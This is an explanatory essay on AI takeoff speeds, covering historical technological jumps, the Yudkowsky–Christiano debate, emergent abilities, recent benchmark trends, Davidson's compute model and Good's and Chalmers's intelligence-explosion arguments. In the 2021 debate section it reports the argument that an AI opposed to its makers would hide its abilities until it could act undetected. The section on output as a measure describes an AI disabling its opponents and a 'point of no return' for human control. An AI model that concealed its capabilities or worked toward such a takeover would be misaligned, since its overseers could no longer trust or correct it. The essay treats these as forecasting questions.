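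AI Impacts gives an economic reason why value for money might move smoothly when technical measures jump. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first gun to reach it would be much more useful but also much more expensive, so bullet speed would jump while value for money barely changed. The same incentive should apply to AI, where a threshold that promised huge profits would attract investment long before anyone could cross it cheaply.

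The atomic bomb is poor evidence for this mechanism, however. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before their use, so nobody had been waiting for them to become worth their price. The smooth trend in cost-effectiveness also did not last. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* finds that the wartime bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing. By 1950, when the stockpile had passed a hundred, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper. A government that tracked cost instead of explosive power would have gained perhaps five years.

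### Progress hidden behind a threshold

Several of the ten large jumps came from steady progress that didn't show up on the relevant measure. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. It would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes got faster as their range grew, and the first to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes therefore showed up in the record for crossing speed all at once.

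The first ballistic missile to cross the ocean was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, because a missile without power for most of its flight must travel at around 7,000 knots to get that far. Grace points out that someone who watched rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted this jump. A discontinuity on one measure may therefore be predictable from another.

### From apes to humans

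Human level could be a threshold of this sort for AI if weaker systems were of little use. The wiki entry *Sudden emergence* is named after researcher Ben Garfinkel's term for a jump *to* human-level AI after years of mostly inconsequential systems. People often confuse this with explosive growth *from* human level onwards, which could happen even if AI reached that level gradually. AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump near human level and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

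The argument from human evolution has had the most influence. Scott Alexander sets it out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his account of a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees roughly quadrupled the number of neurons but made little difference to the world. The step from chimpanzees to humans roughly quadrupled the number again and led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. That step took only about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. If AI progressed in the same proportion, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about one year of its seventy-year history.

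Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at living as chimpanzees, which had little to do with designing tools or accumulating culture. Simple changes that would have helped with those things could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would adopt such changes early. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years before opening a sales department. Its sales would then jump, but only because its managers had oddly neglected selling until then.

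Yudkowsky answers that humans weren't selected for engineering either. Natural selection rewarded chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet the resulting brain could also build a nuclear plant. He infers that some small change in a mind's design must open up many abilities at once, regardless of who is searching for better designs or why.

I. e., both sides can accept that simple and powerful changes exist.

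A comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out that the dispute is over whether AI developers would overlook a simple change that causes a large jump in ability. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a reason to think that the largest such change has already happened. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slight genetic changes carry over. Humans escaped this by teaching one another. AI developers never faced the problem, since they can copy a trained system and train new ones on centuries of human writing.

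The evolutionary record is a single case showing that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence that people who constantly test their systems would discover such a change late and all at once. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply at length, but its arguments moved its author only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### A missing ingredient

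Perhaps AI lacks one crucial idea, and systems will stay limited until somebody finds it. Yudkowsky's examples are the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which was not a failed design with four times the wingspan, and the Hiroshima bomb, which was not a bigger version of an older bomb.

AI Impacts answers that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things. Even a great idea usually needs a lot of supporting work before it produces results. Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which was far ahead of earlier Go programs. Christiano replied that the comparison has to account for the change from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team, since things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. By that reasoning, a jump is less likely now that AI attracts enormous investment.

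If the missing idea did come late, easy copying would make its effects larger, because a new program of human-level ability could run at once on all the computers then in use. But copying does not cause a jump by itself. When a new audio player spreads to millions of machines, it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying a new AI system would not cause a jump either, unless the system were already far better than the one before.

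### A threshold for self-improvement

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for AI self-improvement is a nuclear pile, an early reactor. When a neutron splits an atom, it releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. At 0.999 a chain reaction dies out after about a thousand splits on average, while at 1.001 it can grow until something stops it. If each improvement that an AI system makes to itself leads to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size, its improvements might grow in the same way. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, warns that this behaviour has nothing to do with the jump in explosive power described above, which came from the greater energy in atomic nuclei.

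The comparison shows that a tiny change in a cause can completely alter the eventual result, but not that the result comes quickly. With a factor of 1.001, the reaction is only 2.7 times larger after a thousand generations and about 22,000 times larger after ten thousand. Generations in a nuclear pile last a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI took a month, the rate of improvement would take nearly sixty years to double at the same factor. A sudden takeoff therefore needs short generations, or a factor that rises well above 1 soon after crossing it.

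Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the gap between them could be a month or even an hour. The length of the gap depends on how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. Researchers can estimate this, but they can't settle it by invoking a "threshold".

### Brain emulation

Of the routes to human-level AI, whole brain emulation may be the most likely to pass through a useless middle stage. A model with most of a brain's connections in the right place might behave like a severely injured brain, or produce only noise, and so have no economic value. Fixing the last errors could then make it as valuable as a skilled worker.

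Researchers would still see progress on the way, in models of simpler brains and of parts of the human one. The price of the first complete emulation also matters, and it depends on which technology comes last. An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a model of how its cells work, and enough computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that computing costs halve every two years and the first emulation costs $10,000 an hour to run, for work that a person does for $100 an hour. Emulations would then take about 13 years to become competitive, and everyone could see this coming. But if the lack of a good cell model delayed the first emulation by those 13 years, it would cost $100 an hour from the start. After another 13 years of delay, it would start at about $1 an hour.

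So emulation could cause a real jump in the cost of skilled work, provided that computing power is not the last requirement to be met. The aeroplane followed the same pattern, with rising speed in place of falling computing costs. Emulation is also the only route on which cheap hardware would be a warning sign while the emulated minds still did nothing useful.

### The debate of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these arguments in a long written exchange about *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano published in 2018. *Takeoff Speeds* claims that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The reasoning is that if many people want a thing and a slightly worse version is easier to make, somebody will usually make the worse version first. There is also a financial incentive to build the weaker system first, since anyone who could pay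 for a system able to take over the world could have paid half as much, months earlier, for one that made a fortune.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions come first but denies that their effects are proportionate. Chimpanzees share most of the machinery of the human brain but have far less than a tenth of our impact, and no cryptocurrency developed a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas did a tenth of its business. An hour before the Chicago nuclear pile first went critical in 1942, it was only slightly less reactive. He argues that one can always find something that changed smoothly, but often only afterwards, when it is clear which measure mattered.

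Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Historians could later draw one smooth curve through both years, but that would have done little to help people living through the second. The criticism applies well to the *Great Eastern*, because the ship looks almost ordinary on a hyperbola only to someone who already knows to draw one.

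Yudkowsky adds two reasons why the outside world might see a jump even if AI abilities improve smoothly. First, regulation could keep useful systems off the market for years, as with self-driving cars, but would not restrain an AI that ignored the rules. Second, a system that wanted to act against its makers would have reason to hide its abilities until it could succeed. If it could conceal only 95 per cent of what it was doing, it would wait to act until it could conceal everything.

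It is easier to derive predictions from Christiano's view than from Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and slow progress through the human range on many tasks. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to grow at an ordinary rate until everyone suddenly died. Years of ordinary growth would fit that view, but they would also fit the view that no such catastrophe is coming, so they are weak evidence either way. The two discussed bets about 2025 but had trouble finding events on which their views clearly differed. Alexander reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so he was less certain than his role in the debate suggests.

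### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small language models did no better than chance but performance rose suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these jumps often resulted from how the tasks were scored.

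Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right to earn any credit, and its errors are independent. If it gets each digit right half the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per digit it solves about one in nine, and at 95 per cent it solves six in ten. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to do arithmetic. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, many of the apparent jumps became gradual improvements.

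Later work gave each side some support. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) described predicting the model's success on a set of programming problems from the results of much smaller models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring. The steep curve may also be the one that matters in practice, because a person who needs the whole sum to be right has no use for partial credit.

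All these graphs showed ability against the size of a model or the computing used to train it. A steep rise on such a graph becomes a sudden jump over time only if developers skip the sizes in between, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-3 about a hundred times larger than GPT-2.

### Recent trends in AI

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions and that people can solve completely, seem at first to show a clear jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September. The last score was measured with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games), which the foundation uses to compare models on equal terms.

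A straight line through the first two scores rises by a little over seven percentage points a month, so the September score came about three months ahead of that line. But percentages are a poor scale near 0 and 100. If we plot the logarithm of the odds of success instead, the September score lies almost on the line through the other two, so the jump disappears. Three scores are hardly enough to establish a trend, and there was none before March because the test did not exist yet.

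The choice of harness made a larger difference than either scale. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's context. Placing that score after July's 30 per cent would create an apparent leap by comparing two different tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows hardly any jump. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year. At that rate a 17-point gain takes between fourteen and fifteen months, so Astra was less than two months ahead of the trend.

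Epoch found that the best score on the index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year compared with an implied 8 or so. As of September 2026, the frontier is roughly two years ahead of where the old trend would have put it. That lead built up gradually over more than two years, and no single model accounts for it. The slope changed without a jump, which was unusual among the historical trends that AI Impacts studied.

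METR's time horizons, the task lengths described earlier, show a similar pattern. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, and most estimates since 2024 put the doubling time at three to four months. This looks much more like Christiano's slow passage through the human range than a sudden arrival. But METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level by spring 2026, so the chart would not show a jump beyond that point.

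By the standards of the historical study, recent AI has had no discontinuity on these measures, but those standards suit slow technologies better than fast ones. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is thirty doublings, or a factor of about a billion. A jump of one year's progress would not count even as a moderate discontinuity, yet it would multiply the time horizon by eight, taking a system from 12 hours of skilled work to 96, which is more than two working weeks. Being a year ahead of trend matters little for a bridge or a cathedral, but an AI system that jumped that far could go from needing daily checks to working alone for a fortnight.

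## Transformative change and the measures of takeoff speed

A jump in AI capabilities may take years to affect the economy, which can also change enormously without one. In his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who models the economics of AI, distinguishes "capabilities takeoff speed", which is how quickly AI improves around human level, from "impact takeoff speed", which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. Whether a change is transformative depends only on its effect. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or slow are often talking about the speed of different things.

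### Where the clock starts and stops

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the calendar time between roughly human-level machine intelligence and strong superintelligence. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he defined strong superintelligence as intelligence vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, reports that Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one.

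The start and end points of this measure are hard to identify, because AI will probably overtake people at some tasks long before others. Tobias Baumann, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, therefore prefers to track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. He also allows for measuring time in "economic time", which passes faster when the economy grows faster. A calendar year in which output doubles would count as 23 years of growth at 3 per cent.

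In his chart of takeoff, Bostrom also assumes that humanity's combined ability stays constant, drawing it as a flat line for the machine to cross. Robin Hanson, reviewing the book on his blog Overcoming Bias, inferred that the leading project must be keeping its innovations to itself while the tools available to everyone else hardly improve. If those tools did improve, the line would rise, and the machine would have to reach a higher level to cross it.

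Paul Christiano measures takeoff by world output instead. In *Takeoff Speeds*, he forecasts that output will double within four years before it first doubles within one year. By his measure, takeoff is slow if this forecast comes true and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the present rate. Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects of AI, including military ones.

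A takeoff counts as slow only if the four-year doubling of output ends before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because a sudden one-year doubling after a few years of ordinary growth is itself part of a four-year doubling. If output never doubles within a year, the takeoff is neither slow nor fast. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* suggests the term "no takeoff" for the belief that growth will never reach a very high level, perhaps 30 per cent a year.

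Davidson's own measure is the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means organisations would find it profitable to automate the task and could do so within a year if they gave it priority. "Automate" means there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work needs. He admits that 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5 per cent, while by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the economy.

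Bostrom's clock thus starts at about the point where Davidson's stops. A forecast of "three years" on one says nothing about the other.

### One path, several verdicts

Suppose that world output grows like this:

| Year | Growth | Output at end of year (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 9% | 1.18 |
| 4 | 16% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 30% | 1.78 |
| 6 | 60% | 2.84 |
| 7 | 100% | 5.69 |

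Output first doubles within a single year in year 7. It grows by a factor of about 2.6 over the four years before that, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, even though annual growth rises from 3 per cent to 100 per cent in six years.

Now suppose that output grows by 3 per cent every year until a year in which it doubles. Over the preceding four years it grows by only about 13 per cent, so the takeoff is fast. The test separates these two paths well. It detects whether the world gets a few years of extraordinary growth as a warning, but people who hear "slow" may imagine far more time than that.

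Whether a takeoff counts as slow also depends on the intervals used. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. In the table, output doubles over years 5 and 6 together. If growth had been 3 per cent a year before the table starts, output would have grown to only about 1.5 times its starting level over the eight years before year 5. The same path is therefore slow by the four-and-one test but fast by the eight-and-two test.

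The other measures need information that the table doesn't contain. Suppose AI could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks at the start of year 3 and all of them by the end of year 5, and strong superintelligence arrived at the end of year 7. Davidson's measure would give three years and Bostrom's two, which he would call moderate. All of these descriptions would be correct.

Steady progress in AI can also produce an abrupt change in output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a much larger remainder. The AI part can grow smoothly and still barely affect the total until it is nearly as large as the rest. A reply to that essay works out how fast the AI part would have to grow to fail Christiano's test. It assumes that AI and people do interchangeable work and sets human output at 1. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles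 within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total roughly doubled over those four years. A little growth in human output would complete that doubling and make the takeoff slow.

If AI output grew tenfold each year, total output would first double within a year when AI output went from 1/8 to 10/8 of human output. With human output growing at 3 per cent, the total would have risen by only about a quarter over the preceding four years, so the takeoff would be fast. On these assumptions, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output growing slightly more than threefold each year, and growth can be smooth on either side of it.

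### How Davidson's model works

Davidson published his model in 2023 in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He treats every advance in AI as an increase in "effective compute", which is the computing used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If better algorithms let developers train an equally good system with half as many calculations, effective compute has doubled. For the largest training run in the world,

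effective compute = software efficiency × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

The length of takeoff then depends on how much more effective compute the second milestone needs than the first, and on how quickly developers can add it.

Davidson's best guess for the gap was a factor of 10,000, though he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which gives a factor of about 100,000. A comparison with brain size gave a smaller number. In people, a brain 10 per cent larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, and by what he called heroic extrapolation, a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points. A model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training compute, which would make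 the gap a factor of 100.

He then estimated how fast people would cross the gap if nobody used AI to speed up the work. Spending, chips and algorithms together would roughly triple effective compute each year, and takeoff would last eight years. Treating the bottlenecks more fully raised the estimate to about twelve years.

The full model adds the feedback. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can do. That share determines how much AI adds to software research, chip research, and the economy that pays for both. These gains make the next training run larger, and the model repeats the calculation.

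Automating half the tasks in research at least doubles the work done, because people can concentrate on the other half. AI can do far more of the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit the total. With Davidson's preferred setting for this bottleneck, automating half the tasks increases the work done between twofold and eightfold, and automating 75 per cent increases it between fourfold and 64-fold. The feedback from automating research cut takeoff from twelve years to about five.

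Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The median takeoff was about three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median was shorter than five years partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible: if human-level AI needs little compute, the gap below it can't be huge. In many runs AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so the feedback was already strong when takeoff began. After allowing for things the model omits, Davidson kept a personal median of three years but widened the range to between 0.3 and 20. He thought superintelligence would probably follow within another year.

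On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a sample calculation to show why the last stage is so quick. Training a system takes far more computing than running it. Under his assumptions, a tenth of the computing used to train the first human-level AI could run 100 million copies as software researchers. If doubling software efficiency by then took four million researcher-years, the copies could do it in about two weeks, or a month allowing for some delay. This assumes the work divides neatly among them. Alexander found that the explosive growth disappeared from the model when he set either the benefit of adding more researchers or AI's ability to replace other inputs close to zero.

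The three-year median is a forecast from 2023, and some of its inputs soon looked outdated. The model includes a "wake-up", when investors grasp the economic potential of AI and spending accelerates. Davidson guessed this would happen around 2034, which Alexander already thought was far too late when he reviewed the report in 2023. An earlier wake-up brings human-level AI closer but doesn't necessarily shorten takeoff. Developers can cross the gap quickly by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, but those who do this early will have less room to do it again later. Faster software progress does shorten takeoff, and Davidson had conservatively assumed that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, when most measurements in particular fields gave one to two.

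Later forecasters have mostly used different measures instead of updating the three-year estimate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden start from AI that can do all the research on AI software. They tentatively put the chance that more than three years of progress would then happen in less than one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts about a year between AI that outperforms the best programmers and superintelligence. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) keeps the link between effective compute and automation but concentrates on investment and world output. None of these gives a new figure for the passage from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks, but they put more weight on what happens after AI has automated its own research,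 a stage that Davidson's 2023 report treated only briefly.

### Why "slow" and "continuous" mislead

Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would take between eighteen months and fifteen years. Many people nevertheless took "slow takeoff" to mean that nothing dramatic would happen for a long time.

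The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a “slow”, or smooth, takeoff could reach superintelligence sooner than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, so AI speeds up research throughout. In a sharp takeoff, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Even if both reached superintelligence on the same date, the smooth takeoff would bring large effects earlier.

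On that last condition, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of part of their debate, that the two sides do not agree on the date of superintelligence. If a sharp takeoff would end in ten years and a smooth one in twenty, the smooth one might have had only modest effects by year ten. Christiano's claim that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner therefore holds only for a given end date. Neither the smoothness of a curve nor the length of takeoff determines how far away takeoff is.

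A comment under the essay on "slow" gives an example of a takeoff that is smooth, short and distant. Suppose the first transformative AI needs a third as many training calculations as superintelligence, which needs 10^34. Both may be decades off, but developers who increase their training runs steadily could go from transformative AI to superintelligence in a year.

The word "continuous" can also mislead. Mathematically, a continuous curve has no gaps, but it can be as steep as you like. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the points a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely. In discussions of AI, "continuous" often means that progress stays roughly in line with earlier trends. But somebody who extended the trend of the eighteenth century would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

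Several people have proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", as replacements. The best suggestion, also from the comments, is to state a starting point, an end point and a length of time instead of using paired labels. One commenter who thinks about government policy measures from when senior officials realise that human-level AI is coming to when AI systems could together take over the world if they tried. This would be awkward to measure, but it covers the time when an unusual government response is both possible and useful.

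### Events that output may miss

Before he worked on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and that output is the wrong thing to watch. Faster growth and a point of no return would both follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. An AI system might be able to disable its opponents in weeks, while firms might take years to put the same technology to use.

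Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, though growth in world output didn't pick up much until around 1850. A critic replied that growth of 0.14 per cent a year was already high by earlier standards. Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 as the moment when growth began to look unusual, and that the outcome was largely settled by then. The example shows that power can shift before economic growth accelerates. It doesn't show how often this happens, and an AI takeover would differ from colonial conquest in many ways.

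Yudkowsky expects no warning sign in world output. He argues that output tends to return to its trend because many things besides technology hold it there. People can already design a vaccine in a day, and approval takes most of the remaining time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change when patients received it.

Output is also a poor measure of very large gains in only part of the economy. Suppose half of a fixed basket of goods, by cost, becomes ten times cheaper to produce while the rest stays the same. The whole basket now costs 55 per cent of what it did, so the same resources produce about 1.8 baskets. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, they would produce about 2.0, so the further thousandfold improvement would raise output by only about 10 per cent.

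Christiano was not persuaded, because he expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so that firms could use a system in the months or years before a much better one replaces it. Others who favour the output test add that regulation which survives growth of 2 or 3 per cent may not survive growth of 20 or 30, because countries that refused the technology would fall behind their neighbours. These replies are strongest if useful AI exists for several years before dangerous AI does. If the gap is a few months, even quick adoption would barely show up in annual figures. Output therefore works much better as a measure of how far AI has transformed the economy than as an early warning of dangerous AI.

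### When adoption sets the pace

On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggests that much of the remaining disagreement about AI is about what happens after AGI. Many sceptics now expect AGI within a few years but think it will change the physical world slowly. She would ask how many years of progress in batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. Some people expect centuries of progress within months. Others think AI must first automate factories and chip production too, but that it would still transform the world within years. Sceptics think AI might speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down.

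The most developed version of the sceptical view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage moves only as fast as people and institutions change. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and users need to see a system work reliably before they trust it.

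A new general-purpose technology can reduce growth at first. In *The Economics of Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how firms may bear the costs of restructuring before they see the benefits. Output could therefore stay flat while AI progresses rapidly and firms are already changing substantially.

There is a serious objection to reading Davidson's three years as a forecast of economic change, because his model ignores the delay between developing AI and deploying it, and his milestones concern what AI *could* readily automate. Suppose AI went from being able to automate 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent in three years, but institutions adopted it so slowly that world growth never exceeded 5 per cent. Davidson's measure would count this as a short takeoff, but Christiano's would not count it as a takeoff at all, because output would take at least fourteen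 years to double.

The comparison with electricity is weaker where AI can do the work of adoption itself. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but a digital mind able to do any professional's intellectual work could rewrite a firm's software, plan its reorganisation and train its staff. It could also take over an existing job, using the same documents and programs as the person who held it. Building work, clinical trials, legislation and the need to gain users' trust would still delay adoption. AI firms face few of these delays when they use AI in their own research, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent AI from improving quickly in their laboratories.

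## The argument from human-level minds to an intelligence explosion

The case for expecting AI to improve quickly once it does its own research is older than any of today's AI laboratories. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made it in three sentences. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
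2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn, and the gains would stay large enough to keep the series going.
5. There would therefore be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good asserts that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without stating step 4. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that an explosion "will clearly occur" once a machine is good enough to design a better one.

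But a series of ever better machines may not get very far. Suppose their intelligence, on some scale, runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one without end, but none reaches 2.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument that a teacher offered at a talk in Berkeley. A superteacher would be someone who teaches better than every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that the parody fails because the pupils of a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not become 10 per cent better teachers, and the capacity of their brains may limit them anyway. Good's argument has the same form, so it too needs a reason to think that the gains carry over.

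Good's argument also starts well above human level. He thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. That was a guess, and the step from human level to ultraintelligence needs a separate argument.

### Chalmers's stricter version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restates the argument in steps, so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+, unless something he calls a defeater prevents it.

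His time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but he doesn't rely on it. Taking decades to go from human level to superintelligence would be a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but it is not obvious how people could improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more exact emulation is more faithful to the original brain, not more intelligent. The first human-level digital mind could therefore come from a method that is not extendible. Chalmers still expects emulations to help, because they could run on faster hardware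 or in large groups and look for an extendible method themselves. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, is easier to extend, because people can keep improving the learning algorithm.

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one system is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it could design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best system the other could design.

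Suppose that people have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of 1.1, so their G′ is at least 1.1. The machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its makers, so its G′ is at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and it can build a machine of that level. The same reasoning applies to each machine in turn, so intelligence reaches at least 1.1^n after n generations. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations at 10 per cent each, or seven if every generation doubles intelligence. The thesis therefore has to hold for only a few dozen generations, and for only one type of system that people know how to build.

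This supplies what Good left out, if the proportionality thesis is true. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that each gain might be exponentially smaller than the last, so that the series reached a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, because a machine counts as the next generation only if it beats its maker by a fixed amount. He is right about the logic, but such generations might not keep coming. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument here. His paper drew 26 commentaries, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on the thesis.

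The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. G could be programming ability, for example. People would then care about the explosion only if other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers thinks the ability to do science is more likely to rise than the ability to be happy.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. It could be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or it could be a motive. Chalmers considers motives the most likely defeaters. People might refuse to build such machines or stop others from building them, and the machines might not want successors. Good (1962) had already seen that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, though he thought people could get round this by letting it improve itself.

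These exceptions make the argument harder to refute but less useful as a forecast. If a shortage of electricity stopped progress just above human level, Chalmers's conclusion would still hold, because it only covers cases where nothing prevents further progress.

### Faster minds and cleverer minds

Chalmers distinguishes two processes that popular accounts often merge. In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one. In a speed explosion, machines design faster computers to run on, so each design cycle takes less time, as in the earlier example of computers that reach infinite speed after four years. Either process could happen without the other.

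Chalmers also combines growth in speed with growth in intelligence. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many rounds then finish within four years, and both speed and intelligence go to infinity.

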